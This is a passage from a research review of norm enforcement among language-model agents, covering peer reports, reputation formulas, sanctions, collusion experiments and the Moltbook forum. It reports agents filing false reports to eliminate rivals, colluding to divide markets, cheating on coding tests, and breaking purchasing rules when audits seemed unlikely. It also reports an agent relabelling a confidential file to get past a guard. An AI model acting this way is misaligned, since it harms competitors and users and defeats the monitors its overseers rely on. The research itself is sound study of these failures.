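The experiments assumed perfect monitors and rational drivers whose preferences the system knew. Neither assumption suits an open marketplace. *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) uses an estimate of the agents' preferences instead, but still assumes that they are rational and respond to sanctions.

Agents like Elm's would mislead the system. Suppose a fifth of sellers run scripts that ignore every fine. Even if all the others obeyed, the violation rate would stay at 20 per cent, so the marketplace would achieve its objective at most 80 per cent of the time. If the target were 85 per cent, the system would keep raising fines until it reached the maximum. The additional fines would deter nobody and fall mainly on the merchants whose scripts could not interpret them.

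The same data could help the platform notice the problem. If raising the fine from 100 to 500 euros had no effect on certain sellers, their agents might be unaware of the norm. But the agents might instead belong to merchants who can afford the fine or plan to abandon their accounts, so the platform would still have to investigate.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues revise the content of norms without knowing the agents' preferences in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022). An outside evaluator, human or automated, labels each record of an individual agent's behaviour as good or bad for the system's objectives. The method then looks for a version of the norm that forbids more of the bad behaviour and less of the good.

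Suppose the marketplace has 100 such records of kettle sales, of which 30 led to accidents. The current ban forbids 40 of these sales, including 25 of the dangerous ones. It misclassifies 20 sales, since it forbids 15 safe ones and permits 5 dangerous ones. A narrower ban that forbade the same 25 dangerous sales but only 5 safe ones would misclassify 10. Deciding whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, so Dell'Anna and colleagues use a faster method that searches for a better norm instead of a perfect one. In a simulation of motorway traffic, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals.

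The method treats the agents as black boxes, but it assumes that the system tells every entering agent about the norms and sanctions, and that the agents take them into account. A more accurate ban would still help the platform avoid fining Elm for harmless sales, but it would not stop dangerous ones, because Elm's script would sell the same kettles under either version of the ban.

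## False reports and how to weigh them

A platform that cannot watch everything can ask its members for peer reports, which are claims by one agent that another has violated a norm. A seller that loses customers to Birch may notice a kettle sale that every monitor missed. But the same seller would benefit if the platform expelled an honest rival, so it has an incentive to report falsely. This incentive hardly matters in the token scheme of Alechina and colleagues, because a checker must supply evidence that others can easily verify. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies what language-model agents do when a report needs no proof, and how a platform can weigh such reports.

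### Three competitions

The agents competed in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Agent's task in each round | Reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Post an advertisement for its product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot | Answer the same request as a random opponent | One point for winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
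| Fishery | Catch up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The number of fish caught | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

The first two environments had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the fishery had between 4 and 20. The lake starts with 3,000 fish, and the remaining stock grows back a little after each round. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. Twenty agents that always took the maximum would empty the lake in their second round of fishing.

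Half of the agents in each simulation were compliant. Every agent's prompt included the norms and described reporting violations as every agent's responsibility. In each round, an agent could report any number of others, giving a reason for each report. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing. Agents could see who had been removed but not who had reported them. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran every setting with eight random seeds.

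They produced the non-compliant agents in two ways. The first was finetuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They finetuned a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They trained the compliant agents on the same amount of good advice and secure code, so that only the content differed.

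The other non-compliant agents got their instructions from one of three prompts. The first told the agent to win at any cost, the second also hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the third explicitly told it to file reports for that purpose. Their compliant counterparts had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

### Who filed false reports

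The finetuned agents broke the norms far more often than the compliant agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. One agent planned to report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent private messages asking other agents to report somebody. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. The number of false reports grew when they doubled the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. Increasing the number of competitors made no clear difference.

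In the fishery, the same finetuned agents reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. An honest advertiser takes as many votes from its rivals as a dishonest one, so a rival gains equally from removing either. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits most from reporting the real offenders.

In a sample of transcripts, the judge that Ye and Steinhardt used to identify violators flagged 55 per cent of agents in the fishery, 31 per cent in marketing, and 56 per cent in the chatbot environment, where false reports were frequent. So the accuracy of reports in the fishery probably wasn't due to violators being so common that even careless reports usually named one. Reports there may have been more accurate partly because violations were easier to see. Each fishing agent received a list of all the others'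 catches, whereas a marketing agent saw only the most popular 4 to 16 posts. But this visibility did not guarantee accuracy, since agents prompted to win at any cost filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the finetuned agents did.

### From automatic removal to reputation

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for handling reports. The simplest, *Naive*, removes every agent that anyone reports. With finetuned violators in the marketing and chatbot environments, it removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. In the fishery, with the prompt to win at any cost, false reports led it to remove most agents within three rounds.

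*Checked* sends each report to a verifier, a very small language model that costs little to run. The verifier reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of actions, and the platform removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation. If Birch falsely reported Alder for selling recalled kettles, Alder would now probably stay. But Birch could send the same report again next round for free, and the platform would have to pay for another check.

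*Backfire* removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. Birch could then lie only until the verifier rejected one of its reports. This rule would also remove an honest agent that misread a listing, or one whose accurate report the verifier wrongly rejected.

*RepVote* lets an agent lose influence gradually instead:

1. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3 as a reporter.
2. When an agent files a report, the platform adds the agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score.
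3. Once the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target, and the platform removes the target if it finds a clear violation.
4. The platform updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

A single report from a new agent therefore triggers a check, but one from an agent with a reputation of 0.5 does so only if it has support. This is meant to save the effort of checking reports from known liars.

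*EscRepVote* works the same way but punishes false reports more heavily, and each one more heavily than the last.

### Three formulas for reputation

Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has accepted and *f* the number it has rejected. RepVote calculates reputation as

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

The constants have the same effect as starting every agent with two accepted reports and one rejected report. An agent that files one false report in every three can keep its reputation close to 2/3 indefinitely. Ye and Steinhardt call this laundering.

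A heavier penalty makes laundering harder. If each rejected report counts *k* times, the formula becomes

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *kf*)

EscRepVote counts the first rejected report *k* times, the second 2*k* times, the third 3*k* times, and so on. These penalties add up to *kf*(*f* + 1)/2, so reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *kf*(*f* + 1)/2)

With *k* = 3, the setting in the main experiments, an agent that lies in half of its reports fares as follows.

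| Formula | 2 valid and 2 false | 10 valid and 10 false | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (RepVote) | 4/7 = 0.57 | 12/23 = 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 4/11 = 0.36 | 12/43 = 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Escalating penalty (EscRepVote) | 4/14 = 0.29 | 12/178 = 0.07 | 0 |

An agent keeps its full influence if its formula gives at least 2/3. For *f* false reports, this requires 2*f* valid reports with equal weights, 6*f* with the fixed penalty and 3*f*(*f* + 1) with the escalating penalty. Out of 300 reports, an agent could therefore make up to 100 false ones under the first formula, 42 under the second and 9 under the third. Ye and Steinhardt prove that with an escalating penalty, an agent cannot sustain any constant share of false reports above zero.

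The proof applies to honest mistakes too. If an agent tries to report accurately but has one report in ten rejected, its reputation under EscRepVote is 0.73 after 10 reports and back to 0.67 after 20. After 100 reports it has fallen to 0.36, about half a newcomer's level, compared with 0.89 under RepVote. Few agents would file that many reports in 15 rounds, so the experiment would hardly show the problem. A marketplace that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire, which the formula does not do.

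A low reputation also delays checks more than it prevents them. An agent with three rejected reports and no accepted ones has a reputation of 2/21. If the cumulative suspicion score carries over between rounds, this agent could still trigger a check by accusing the same target in seven successive rounds. The target would be safe as long as the verifier judged correctly.

### Results

A good mechanism removes many violators and few compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as a simulation proceeds. *Normalized AUC* is the area under this curve divided by the area under a diagonal line over the same range. The diagonal represents random removal, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

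For example, if a mechanism steadily removes 60 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of compliant agents, the two areas are 0.06 and 0.02, and the score is 3. A mechanism that removes 6 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of compliant agents also scores 3. The score measures how selective a mechanism is, not how many violators remain at the end.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
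|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
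| Chatbot, hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

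EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, one more than EscRepVote, and all five involved agents whose prompt encouraged misuse. These agents lie so often that Backfire soon removes them. But Backfire also had the worst score, 0.72, against finetuned agents in the chatbot environment, because it removed too many honest reporters. An operator that doesn't know what kind of violators to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

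Ye and Steinhardt write that Checked did better than Naive in all 12 settings, but the rounded scores show a tie in the last one. That setting had so many false reports that a weak verifier made little or no difference.

Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one mechanism is better than another. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different values of *k*, they ran EscRepVote again at *k* = 3 with four seeds instead of eight. Its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 for marketing with finetuned agents, and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 for the chatbot environment with agents told to win. These differences between runs of the same mechanism are larger than many of the gaps between mechanisms. The tests do support some extra penalty for false reports, since *k* = 1 was never the best of the four values tried and *k* = 3 was best in six of nine settings.

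Reputation improved the platform's decisions but did not reliably reduce the verification they needed. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's capacity than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings and more in the other 4. Its use ranged from 63 to 171 per cent of Checked's and averaged 99 per cent over all settings. Backfire used less than Checked in 9 settings and averaged 95 per cent of Checked's use.

### What the simulations leave out

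All the violators had the norms in their prompts, unlike Elm's pricing script. A script like Elm's cannot file false reports, but others could accurately report its kettle sales. Every mechanism except Naive would then depend on the verifier to confirm the violation. The platform would remove Elm, the harshest response available. Ye and Steinhardt suggest suspensions and reduced visibility as milder penalties for future designs.

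Ignorance can also cause false reports. If Cedar's agent didn't know that the platform had lifted a recall, it might report sellers for trades that are now allowed. EscRepVote would give its reports less weight without establishing why they were wrong, whereas Backfire would expel it. This is an advantage of the reputation formulas in an open system, although the experiment did not test it.

Membership was fixed, and removed agents could not return. On a marketplace, a reporter whose reputation had fallen to 0.07 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. Fake identities are already common on registries where agents receive public ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers on three blockchains as probable fakes because they shared sources of funding.

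After each simulation, a language model, GPT-5-mini, also judged which agents were violators, and one clear violation in any round was enough. Ye and Steinhardt found that it agreed with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, but missed 20 to 24 per cent of the violators that GPT-5.4 found. When a mechanism removed one of these missed violators, the score counted the removal as a mistake.

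GPT-5-mini could read the agents' private reasoning, but the platform's verifier read only their actions. This is realistic for an operator that cannot see agents' reasoning, but it limits what peer reports can achieve. Suppose a buyer reports that Birch sold a recalled kettle by private e-mail. The verifier would find no such sale in Birch's recent actions on the platform and would probably reject the report, so the buyer would lose reputation for telling the truth. A marketplace would have to let reporters attach evidence, such as the e-mail, and find a way to detect forgeries. The verifier also reads the reporter's stated reason, which a liar could write to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their agents did not attack the verifier in this way.

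*RAPS*, a system described in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), relies less on a central record. Each agent uses its own dealings with other agents to rate their conduct, and separately rates how trustworthy they are as reporters. When an agent receives a report, it compares the report with what it already believes about the target. A buyer that has had bad experiences could believe the story about the e-mail. But a truthful report about a seller with a spotless record might look suspicious.

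An agent that learns of a violation may copy it instead of reporting it, which leaves no report to weigh. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed teams of three agents in a shared chat and gave each agent a coding task that it could not solve honestly. When a scripted fourth member stayed silent, 62.9 per cent of the agents cheated. The share was 66.2 per cent when the scripted member announced that it had cheated to pass its tests, and 55.7 per cent when it announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report.

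### When punishing others has a price

Agents could make reports for free in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Charging for each report would discourage false ones, but honest agents would then have to pay to uphold the norms. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are willing to pay to uphold norms.

Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the seven. An agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns the most by keeping everything. The group as a whole earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

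Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either rewarded another member with 1 token or punished it by taking away 3. In a group of seven, an agent gained about 15 tokens by keeping all its tokens, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token punishing it.

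The table compares the models with human players in an earlier experiment. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
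| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the others. o1-mini often wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Every model also rewarded more than it punished, while the humans did the opposite. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and o3-mini (high) only once each, so their results are weak evidence. Newer models have since replaced all nine models.

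Later experiments give conflicting results on whether punishment makes language models more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size, and that agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment. The punishment result is secondary in that study, which calls for a replication. By contrast, *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case in which punishment raised contributions, which stayed higher without further punishment. Small details of the set-up may explain part of the difference. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 points.

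These games have no false accusations, because every player sees what the others contributed. A marketplace experiment in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) is closer to an open system. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds, and any of them could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen gradually added up to 16 hostile agents and compared eight arrangements, including public reputation scores, sanctions that carried some loss for the punisher, and formal complaints.

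The most resilient arrangement was mediation, in which agents can have a neutral program carry out a trade for them. When Ng and Shen then improved the hostile agents' prompts to attack it, the best attack reduced the honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent, and the market kept working. When a mediator delivers both sides' goods, neither side can cheat, so nobody has to report a violation or pay to punish one, but this works only for goods that pass through the mediator.

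## Written rules compared with enforced rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent can read a rule, so a marketplace could ask every merchant to paste the recall norms into its agent's prompt. This would cost far less than monitors, fines and appeals. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would be enough by comparing a written prohibition with an enforced one in a simulated market whose firms could raise their profits by colluding.

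### Two firms and two products

In Cournot competition, an economic model from 1838, each firm decides how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The experiment has two firms, each controlled by a language model, and two products, A and B. Suppose that Firm 1 makes A for 40 dollars a unit and B for 50, that Firm 2 has the opposite costs, and that the price of each product is 100 dollars minus half the number of units sold. (These values come from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one extends.)

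| What the firms do | Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price of each product | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 47 and 27 | 63 dollars | 1,444 dollars |
| Divide the market | 60 and 0 | 70 dollars | 1,800 dollars |
| Restrict both products equally | 30 and 30 | 70 dollars | 1,500 dollars |

In the first row, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. The second row shows market division, in which each firm leaves one product to the other. Either firm could then earn another 200 dollars in a single round by making 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if neither does so. The agents cannot exchange messages, but they see up to 30 rounds of prices, outputs, profits and market shares, and they keep notes on their plans.

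Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's outputs divided by their average, which is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. The tier depends on the percentage by which each measure exceeds its value under competition.

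| Tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | None | and none |
| 1, mild | Any, up to 0.25 | or any, up to 0.15 |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | or above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | or above 0.50 |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | or above 0.80 |

A run also reaches tier 3 if the first measure exceeds 0.50 and the second exceeds 0.30, and tier 4 if they exceed 1.0 and 0.50. In the example, complete division produces excesses of 2.67 and 0.86, which is tier 4. Restricting both products equally would count as tier 0, although buyers would pay the same 70 dollars. The tiers therefore measure market division and can miss other ways of keeping prices high.

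### The governance graph

The experiment has three regimes. The first has no governance, and the agents' prompts tell them to maximise long-run profit. The second adds a notice that forbids collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that decisions may be monitored, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores it. The third uses a *governance graph*, which lists the official states a firm can be in and the permitted transitions between them.

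| State | Consequence | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Warning |
| Warning | A public notice but no charge | Active, when the warning expires, or fined |
| Fined | A fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars | Active, credited or suspended |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | Active, or warning if new evidence appears |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Active, when the suspension expires |

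A machine-readable file, the manifest, contains the graph and all the settings. The system publishes it before the first round and does not change it during the run. Like an electronic institution, this design keeps the rules outside the agents, but it does not filter their decisions. Unless a firm is suspended, it can produce whatever it likes within its capacity. The rules take effect through four components:

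- The *Oracle* is an ordinary program that checks public market data against fixed thresholds. It looks for high concentration, high specialisation, simultaneous changes in output, and outputs that stay unusually similar. When it finds enough evidence, it opens a case.
- The *policy program* considers the case and the firm's present state, and requests a transition.
- The *Controller* carries out the transition only if the manifest declares it, the firm is in the right state and any waiting period has ended.
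- The *log* records each case and each transition, whether the Controller allowed or refused it. The system can add entries but not alter them, and each entry includes a code computed from the manifest, so an auditor can check which rules applied.

The published examples of notices come from different runs, so the following case is invented, but it follows the declared rules.

1. In the first four rounds, Firm 2 makes only B. The Oracle opens a case under a rule that obliges firms to choose their quantities independently.
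2. The policy program requests a transition from active to warning, and the Controller carries it out. Firm 2's next prompt states that the firm is under review until round 11 and advises it to diversify.
3. Firm 2 still makes only B, so the Oracle opens another case and the Controller moves the firm to the fined state. At the lowest rate, a profit of 1,800 dollars leads to a fine of 630.
4. Firm 2 starts to make A as well. After two consecutive rounds with concentration no higher than 0.65, it earns a credit. (At that limit, one firm can still have 77 per cent of the sales of a product.)
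5. Firm 2 spends the credit, which reduces its fine by one level and moves it to the credited state. When that state expires without new evidence, the firm is active again.

In step 2 the Controller would have refused a request to suspend Firm 2, because the graph has no transition from active to suspended.

Dividing the market earns each firm 356 dollars a round more than competing, so a fine of 630 dollars makes this unprofitable if the firm expects to pay in more than 56 per cent of rounds. The top rate, however, takes the whole profit whatever the firm produces, so only the prospect of recovering its standing gives the firm a reason to change.

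### Results in the Cournot market

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, inexpensive models that newer ones have since replaced. Three configurations paired a model with itself, and three paired two different models. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six configurations.

| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
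| Runs at tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs at tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs at tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced the mean tier in all six configurations, though no run in any regime reached tier 0. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier for Grok-4 Fast pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60.

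Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat each configuration as one observation and calculate a p-value of 0.031, the lowest their test can produce with six configurations. The configurations also overlap, because they combine only three models. The result is convincing for these models in this game, but it is weaker evidence about other models than one might expect from 90 runs.

The graph used actual sanctions as well as the threat of them to prevent collusion. At least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first sanction came at about round 5 on average. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

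The comparison favours the graph in some ways. Its designers were testing their own framework. Before the main experiment, they tried several versions of the graph and discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion, but they used a single fixed text for the prohibition. They then collected new data for all three regimes, so picking a lucky version of the graph does not alone explain the result, but trying several prohibitions might also have produced a more effective one. The outcome measures also overlap with what the Oracle punishes. A firm that learned to avoid the Oracle's signals for concentration and specialisation would automatically get a lower tier, whatever happened to prices. Profits did fall by 16 per cent, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines.

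The market is also much simpler than an open system. Its two firms cannot leave and return under new names, the Oracle sees all their output, and both can read their notices. A script like Elm's would keep running unchanged after every warning and fine until the Controller suspended it.

A market with more sellers might have less collusion to suppress. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a price-setting game with DeepSeek-R1 agents that aimed for long-term profit. Two sellers kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup rose to 36 per cent with three sellers, then fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Collusion also weakened when the agents had different goals. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the markup from 22 to 10 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21 per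 cent, which fits the finding in the Cournot market that mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones.

### The effect of sanctions and the effect of information

The governance graph gives agents information as well as fines. Every round, agents receive notices that describe the behaviour the Oracle monitors, both firms' standing and how to recover. An agent that followed the advice to diversify would lower its collusion tier even without fines. The written prohibition also forbids specialising in one product, but it then includes an instruction to choose the quantities that maximise the firm's own profit.

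One published notice shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. In round 25, a GPT-5 Mini firm read that it was subject to a penalty rate of 100 per cent. Its most recent penalty was in round 11, but it had continued to receive notices since then.

Separating the effects of notices and fines would require one regime with notices but no fines and another with fines but no notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested neither in the main experiment. They mention earlier trials that varied the prominence of fines, among other settings, but do not publish the results.

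*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closer to this test. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. In one treatment, the prompt warned that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, but the experiment imposed none. In another, the agents received no warning, but a program reduced their profits by an amount that grew as their prices stayed above the competitive level. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge.

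| Treatment | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning without penalties | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalties without a warning | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

A search of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they had noticed the hidden penalties. They apparently adjusted as Maple's agent would, by moving away from prices that earned less. Sanctions can therefore work without information about the rule. But the warning alone achieved about two thirds of the penalties' reduction, so information may explain a good part of the effect in the Cournot market too. These proportions are rough, since the study used one model and seven runs per treatment. Garra did not test a warning and penalties together.

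The merchant's own instructions mattered even more. The table covers agents prompted to avoid actions that undermine profitability. Agents that were instead reminded that lower prices usually sell more had an index of −0.166 without any regulation. A marketplace cannot see or change such instructions. It would also struggle to copy Garra's penalties, which depend on knowing the competitive price and therefore the sellers' costs.

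In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied what agents do when they read about fines that nobody imposes. They tested twelve models as company purchasing assistants. A rule in the prompt required suppliers to have an environmental certificate for purchases above 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800.

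When the prompt stated the rule firmly without mentioning a fine, ten models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96 and 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 per cent for Gemma 4. Breaking the rule also saved 2,400 dollars, so it saved money on average unless an audit was certain. These models seem to have made the same calculation as Birch's agent. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time again when an audit was likely and the fine was 7,200 dollars.

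News about other companies also changed behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of trials when the prompt described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned a small fine, and in 92 per cent when the prompt added that another company had been fined. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. A marketplace that publishes its sanctions might deter agents that have never received one. If it publishes only a small fine and a low risk of detection, it might encourage violations instead.

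Knowing a limit can change what agents request, even when the limit itself stays the same. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing power, with a cap of 30 units each. The agents knew the cap in one condition and did not in another. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30 units, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, compared with 7 when it was visible. Among agents whose goal was the common good, the number rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero in both groups.

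Another way to separate the effect of sanctions from that of information would be to stop the fines halfway through a run and see whether firms return to collusion. *PAVE* (2026) points out that earlier studies of sanctions among language-model agents had not examined what happens when enforcement ends.

### When a written rule is enough

A written rule worked much better in Abdullah X's main experiment than in the Cournot market. An agent had to get a confidential file processed, either by a specialist in its own organisation or by a better one outside. It was allowed to send the file outside only with approval or after an authorised procedure to remove sensitive content. The study compared written rules with "guards", programs that check each action before it takes effect.

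| Arrangement | Violations in 384 trials |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule and the file's original permission | 7 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

The detailed rule explained that translating, summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction. But the guard that relied on the file's current label allowed a transfer if an agent first changed the label to one that permitted it. All 22 violations happened this way, and DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. An enforced rule can therefore do worse than a written one if the software that enforces it relies on a record the agent can change.

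The detailed rule and the better guard both prevented every violation. Agents given the detailed rule never tried to send the file out unlawfully, while agents under the guard tried in 51 trials and the guard stopped them each time. In 44 of those trials, they then completed the task lawfully. Zero violations in 384 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1 per cent, which could mean several violations a day on a busy marketplace.

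The results may differ because sending a restricted file outside is a single act, which an agent can compare with the text of a rule. Market division develops over many rounds, and no single choice of output clearly breaks the prohibition. The Cournot agents also read a request to maximise profit in every round, whereas an agent with a file takes at most six actions and has no competitor. If so, a written rule should work better for the ban on selling recalled kettles than for a norm against price-fixing.

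Even a clear rule can fail under pressure from the agent's own user. When Okamoto and colleagues described the regulation neutrally, mentioned a small fine and had an employee cite an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models. Telling the models to follow the law regardless of the user's request restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash, while the others stayed at 45 per cent or below. A merchant in a hurry could similarly make its selling agent less likely to comply, and the marketplace would see only the resulting sale.

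Enforcement outside the agent does not depend on what the agent has been told. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger accepts or refuses every action. They disabled parts of the agents' decision-making, erased their memories during tasks, gave them false information and replaced them with a language model. The settlement's output changed greatly, but the ledger never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that a task was complete. It refused all 5,455 attempts to act on the false information. This is regimentation, but none of the agents in the study was trying to get around the ledger.

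Sanctions can also fail when a shared resource is too scarce to support every agent, which no rule can change. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of five agents shared a fishery and wrote their own rules, which could include penalties for large catches and the removal of members. Writing rules raised the proportion of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the fishery could not feed all five agents.

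### Agents of many owners on Moltbook

In all these experiments, the researchers chose every model and wrote every prompt. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum, is closer to an open system. Only agents are supposed to post and vote there, while humans watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install independently. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, cites an analysis that found about 770,000 registered agents, of which 12 per cent were active.

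Some agents on Moltbook object when others break what look like local norms. *MoltNet* (2026) examined posts in 189 communities and, with a language model as judge, found at least one clear norm in 130. When posts about minting digital tokens spread across the site, agents complained, even in communities the posts had not reached. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts containing risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced a norm, without any central moderator.

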